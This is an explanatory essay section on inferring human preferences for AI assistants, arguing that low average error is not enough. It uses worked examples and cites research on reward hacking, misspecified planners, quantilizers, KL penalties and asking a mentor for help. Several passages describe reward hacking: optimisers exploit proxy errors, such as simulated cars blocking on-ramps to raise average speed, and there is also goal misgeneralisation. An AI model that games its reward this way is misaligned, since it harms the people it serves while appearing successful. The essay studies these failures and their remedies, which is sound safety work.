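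If the benign reply is right, the program should finish much sooner on real diners than on their twins, and the gap should widen as the record gets longer. If real diners took as long as their twins, and the time for both grew exponentially, that would be the most direct evidence yet that ordinary people's preferences are computationally hard to infer. If real diners do turn out to be faster, the features could help explain why. For example, a real diner might use one ranking at lunch and another at dinner, which would let the program sort the meals almost immediately.

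Equal times would mean little if the twins were easy too, as random instances sometimes are. Researchers would first have to find the number of meals and rankings at which twins are hardest, as they have done for random 3-SAT. The program might also find three rankings that fit but aren't the ones the diner used, so the study should include some simulated diners whose rankings are known.

Researchers have made such comparisons for SAT many times, but apparently not for preference inference. Which records they used would matter a great deal, because most published records of human choices come from experiments that psychologists and economists designed to be easy to analyse.

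## Why success on average may not be enough

Even if these tests show that a fast method infers the values of typical people in typical situations almost perfectly, an assistant that acts on the inferred values could still serve someone badly, because it won't stay in typical situations. It seeks the states with the highest inferred reward, and some of those rewards may be high only because the method got them wrong.

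### One garden in ten thousand

Suppose Ana's city has 10,000 places where she could spend an afternoon. Their true values to her range evenly from 0 to 0.9, except for one garden worth −1, because she is allergic to something that grows there. The observer has never seen her in that garden, and it looks like the parks she loves, so the observer estimates its value as 1. The observer's estimates for all the other places are exactly right.

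The average error over all places is 2/10,000, or 0.0002. A check of 1,000 random places would have only a 10% chance of including the garden. But an assistant that maximises the inferred reward takes Ana to the garden every afternoon, with a regret of 1.9 each time. Picking places at random would have a regret of about 0.45, so relying on an estimate of her values that is almost perfect on average does about four times as much harm as having no estimate.

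The reverse mistake would hardly matter, because if the observer gave −1 to the place she likes best, the assistant would take her to the second-best place, which she likes almost as much. Choosing the place with the highest score therefore picks out overestimates, and the more places the assistant considers, the more likely it is to find one. The table assumes that each place has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of being a trap like the garden.

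| Places the assistant considers | Chance that at least one is a trap |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

An assistant that maximises reward isn't looking for hard instances, but its search can turn up the method's mistakes anyway.

How bad this gets depends on how far the policy departs from the observer's data. Suppose the inferred reward has an average error of $\varepsilon$ on the states in the data, and neither the assistant's policy nor the best policy visits any state more than $C$ times as often as it occurs there. Then the observer misjudges the value of each policy by at most $C\varepsilon$, so

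$$\text{regret}\;\le\;2C\varepsilon .$$

Average-case reductions need the same kind of limit. With $C=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.0002$, the regret is at most 0.004. In Ana's city, where $C$ is 10,000, the same $\varepsilon$ gives a bound of 4, which is more than the greatest possible regret. Levin's definition of average-case ease doesn't help, because it assumes a given distribution of instances, but the assistant's policy creates a new distribution of states. For language models trained on learned rewards, *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore measures success by the value of the resulting policy as well as by prediction error on the original data.

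### The same failure in simulators

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, studied what happens when a program optimises a proxy reward function in place of the true one. The proxy only has to correlate with the true reward on the states and actions that occur under some ordinary "base" policy. It is hackable if a policy that maximises it gets less true reward than the base policy does.

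In the traffic simulator, a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward penalises total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary traffic, higher average speed means shorter commutes. But when a program maximised average speed, its cars blocked the on-ramps, so motorway traffic flowed freely while everyone on the ramps waited indefinitely. The table gives the true reward in three simulators, in thousands for traffic and insulin, and higher is better.

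| Simulator | Base policy | Proxy maximised | Proxy maximised, staying close to base | True reward maximised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin doses | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

People wrote these three proxies by hand. In a further test with a language model, the proxy was a reward model of the kind developers train on human preferences. The true score fell from 16.37 to 9.16, although the "true" reward there also came from a learned model, a larger one. The three simulators were already known examples of this failure, so the results show how severe the failure can be but not how often it occurs.

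A proxy can be completely safe only under strict conditions. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) calls two reward functions unhackable if no change of policy raises one while lowering the other. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the main theorem: if the available policies include some policy and all small variations on it, two unhackable reward functions must rank all the policies identically, unless one of them ranks every policy equally. An inferred reward that gets the ranking even slightly wrong is therefore hackable. Safe but imperfect proxies exist when the list of policies is finite. The definition counts any loss, however small, as hacking, and the 2022 paper stresses that a hackable proxy may never be hacked in practice.

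### A slightly wrong planner

The garden was an isolated mistake, but a wrong assumption about how someone plans can produce many mistakes at once. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even a tiny wrong assumption can do this. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies the same way, to 1, when the rankings are opposite.

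According to one theorem, if the observer's estimate of the discount factor is even slightly wrong, then for some true reward functions the inferred one will be about 0.5 or more away, which means the two are only weakly related. This holds for all the standard planners in any environment where actions make a difference.

For example, somebody offers Ana a payment worth 900 to her today if she takes on a monthly chore forever, starting next month. Each chore costs her 101. With a discount factor of 0.9 a month, all the chores together cost her

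$$\frac{0.9\times101}{1-0.9}=909,$$

so she is 9 better off refusing. The observer knows what the payment is worth to her, and works out the 9 from how often she refuses such offers. But it assumes a discount factor of 0.91, and so concludes that each chore costs her only $909\times0.09/0.91\approx90$. An assistant relying on this would accept 95 on her behalf for doing the chore once today, although she would lose 6 by it. The more someone's choices depend on large amounts that nearly cancel over time, the more damage a small error in the discount factor does.

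An error in the observer's model of how actions change the environment has the same effect. An error about how noisy the person's choices are does no harm, because it only rescales the inferred rewards. An error about discounting is a realistic worry, because most methods assume a constant discount rate. Skalse and Abate note elsewhere that behavioural research suggests people's discount rates change with the length of the delay.

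Another of their theorems implies that two people with nearly opposite preferences can behave almost identically, but this is less alarming than it looks. If Ana prefers the park by 0.001 units of utility and chooses noisily, she might go there 50.025% of the time, while someone with the opposite preference would go 49.975% of the time. An observer could easily confuse the two, but Ana would lose only 0.001 units per trip from the mistake.

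These theorems all require accuracy for every possible reward function, so they are worst-case results about values, much as NP-hardness is a worst-case result about instances. Skalse and Abate suggest that narrowing the set of possible reward functions might avoid some of these results, as long as the set still contains the true one.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They too found that small adversarial biases can ruin the inference. But under an assumption called strong log-concavity, they proved that

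$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\times(\text{average error of the assumed planner}),$$

where $\theta^*$ and $\tilde\theta$ are the true and inferred parameters of the reward function, and $c$ measures how strongly behaviour depends on them. The planner's error is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between true and assumed behaviour, averaged over the states the person visits. The assumption roughly means that making chocolate more rewarding never makes someone who already prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. Many simulated biases fit it, though Hong and colleagues also found a simple navigation problem that doesn't.

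Even this bound doesn't guarantee that an assistant optimising the inferred reward will do well, because it limits only the error in the reward parameters. Hong and colleagues point out that some environments amplify small disagreements between reward functions, so they could not bound the assistant's performance without knowing where it would act.

In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly assuming noisy rationality harmed the inference far more than the irrationality itself did. A person who looks only four steps ahead may walk to a small reward nearby because a large one is more than four steps away. An observer who assumes she considered both will conclude that she doesn't much want the large one.

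### How much people and machines would have to say

An assistant could also ask people what they value. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) analysed how much communication is needed to reach agreement. In the paper's model, $N$ agents, some human and some AI, consider $M$ tasks. Each task has up to $D$ possible states and an objective that scores every state from 0 to 1. The agents start with different beliefs and exchange messages until, on every task, any two of them expect scores within $\varepsilon$ of each other, with probability above $1-\delta$.

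Nayebi proves that for some objectives and starting beliefs, any way of reaching agreement takes at least on the order of

$$M N^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits. This is a bound on communication, so it holds whatever the agents' computing power, and it would hold even if P = NP. It therefore answers a different question from whether inference is tractable. Dora could state her taste in drinks in one bit, yet no efficient observer can infer it from her walk. Conversely, a trillion unrelated values might each be easy to understand once stated, but stating them all would take about a trillion bits.

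The bound is small for moderate numbers of values. For one person, one assistant, 1,000 values and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the bound is about 27,000 bits if the hidden constant is 1, which is a page or two of text. It becomes prohibitive only if there are exponentially many separate objectives, such as one for every state of a large environment. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable and that people should agree on a short list. The claim of intractability depends on human values being that numerous and unrelated, which the theorem doesn't establish.

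In a second result, agents with limited computing power learn about each other's beliefs by sampling. Nayebi constructs a case where two such agents, whose beliefs differ by a small amount $\nu$, need on the order of $1/\nu$ samples before they can start talking. If $\nu$ is $e^{-D}$, where $D$ is the number of states, then 50 states require about $5\times10^{21}$ samples. Nayebi infers that finite samples systematically miss rare states with high losses, and that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces.

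The point about sampling is sound. An observer who samples places in Ana's city at random needs about 46,000 samples for a 99% chance of seeing the garden. The claim about reward hacking goes beyond the proof, which is only about the number of samples needed and doesn't include a policy that seeks high reward. An extremely rare state barely changes anyone's expected score. It becomes dangerous if a policy makes it common and the observer has overestimated its reward.

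### Staying close to observed behaviour

Limiting $C$ lowers the bound $2C\varepsilon$. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, proposed in 2016, does this by choosing at random from the top share $q$ of ordinary options, ranked by inferred reward. No option becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. With $q=0.1$, Ana's assistant chooses among 1,000 places and takes her to the garden once in 1,000 afternoons. Her average regret falls from 1.9 to about 0.05, and nearly all of what remains comes from missing her very favourite places.

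Laidlaw and colleagues prove a more general guarantee. Let $r$ be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and measure each policy's gain over the base policy in standard deviations. Then

$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Here $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's states and actions differ from the base policy's. For a quantilizer making a single choice, it is $1/q-1$. If $r=0.99$ and the proxy rewards follow a bell curve, the guarantee is as follows.

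| Share chosen from | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.76 | 1.35 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 1.27 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | none |

This remedy restores an average-case guarantee that accuracy on ordinary behaviour carries over to the new policy, as long as the new policy isn't too different, but it gives up some of the possible improvement. In the traffic and insulin simulators, staying close to the base policy still achieved more than 80% of the improvement that maximising the true reward did. With pandemic restrictions, it achieved only about a fifth. These figures are also optimistic, because they use the penalty strength that produced the most true reward, and an observer still trying to infer the true reward can't choose it that way.

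Developers of language models usually keep policies close to each other by penalising differences in the actions they choose, but small differences can add up. In the insulin simulator, one policy gave doses only slightly below normal, yet the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore measure closeness by comparing the states that the policies reach.

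The usual penalty, based on KL divergence, can also stop working suddenly. Under this penalty, the optimal policy chooses each option with probability proportional to its base probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is now the inferred reward and a smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. Suppose an option has a base probability of one in 10,000 and an inferred reward 1 higher than all the others. The policy chooses it 1.5% of the time with $\beta=0.2$ and 69% of the time with $\beta=0.1$.

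### Learning from mistakes, and asking first

An assistant can also keep updating its estimate as its policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method that repeatedly retrains the reward model, giving more weight to old examples that the new policy would produce more often. The method improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks. Reweighting can't help if the old data contain no example of the garden, but new data can. If Ana comes home sneezing, the assistant can correct its error after one bad afternoon.

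Success on average is enough only when people can recover from the mistakes. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) considers mistakes that nobody can undo. At each step, an agent either acts or asks a mentor, and its goal is to get through all the steps without a catastrophe. A low average risk isn't enough. A risk of $1/\sqrt{T}$ per step over $T$ steps approaches zero as $T$ grows, but for 10,000 steps it is 1% per step, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe on all of them is about $10^{-44}$.

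They prove that, in general, an agent that asks for help on a share of steps that approaches zero can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. But if what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones, and the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn, both the total extra risk and the share of steps on which the agent asks approach zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to environments where actions have lasting effects, with the weaker guarantee that the average regret per step approaches zero.

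Asking the mentor can therefore restore a guarantee, even one stronger than success on average. But it takes the mentor's time, especially early on, and the agent is only about as safe as the mentor. The first assumption also fails if the assistant's description of the garden matches its description of a safe park, because the assistant would then have no reason to ask.

### Keeping doubt about the reward

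An assistant can maximise the expected reward over all the reward functions that remain plausible, instead of settling on one. If it assigns probability $p$ to the garden being worth −1 and $1-p$ to it being worth 1, the garden's expected value is $1-2p$. Ana's favourite place, worth 0.9, is then the better choice if $p$ is more than 5%.

With the right prior and an exact posterior, this removes the problem on average, because the posterior mean of a place is its expected true value given the evidence, however many other places the assistant compared it with. But the guarantee needs a correct model of the planner, because a wrong one can make the observer confidently wrong. The computation must also succeed wherever the policy goes. For Dora, no efficient observer can compute the posterior. Even without one-way functions, the efficient sampler may be wrong in a small share of cases, and an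 assistant's search could lead it to those cases.

Nayebi recommends concentrating on "safety-critical slices", the states where mistakes would do the most harm. Suppose someone flags 100 of Ana's 10,000 places as potentially dangerous, and the observer spends half its samples on them. If the garden is among them, the observer needs about 900 samples for a 99% chance of seeing it. If it isn't, the observer needs about 92,000, twice as many as before. Concentrating on flagged states is often a good use of limited effort, but it guarantees nothing unless someone can identify the dangerous states before knowing exactly what the person values.

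### The average a safe system would need

A safe system needs low average regret on the states that its own policy brings about. Low average error on the states in its training data isn't enough. One way to ensure this is to require that

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\pi}\big|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)\big|\Big]$$

is small, where $J(\pi)$ is the true value of a policy and $\hat J(\pi)$ its value under the inferred reward. The average runs over people and environments, which the system doesn't choose. The maximum runs over the policies it could adopt, since it may choose any of them. In Ana's city this maximum is 2, although the average error over places is only 0.0002. Restricting the system to policies close to ordinary behaviour lowers the maximum.

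When harm is irreversible, the total risk over the whole time the system is used must also be small. An average over people can also hide failures. If one person in 10,000 has a regret of 1.9 and everyone else has none, the average is 0.00019, but 100 people in a million users still have a regret of 1.9.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) replaces the average over situations with the worst case. In its model, a system can pursue the wrong goal in rare situations and still come within a small margin of the best average score. If those situations make up one in 10,000 and the loss in each is 1, the average loss is only 0.0001. Training to minimise the largest expected regret rules this out, because losses in rare situations are no longer weighted by how rare they are. But the trainer has to be able to measure regret, and an observer who doesn't know a person's values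 can't measure it directly. A system also can't guard against every conceivable reward function, because it would then have at least half of the greatest possible regret, according to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.
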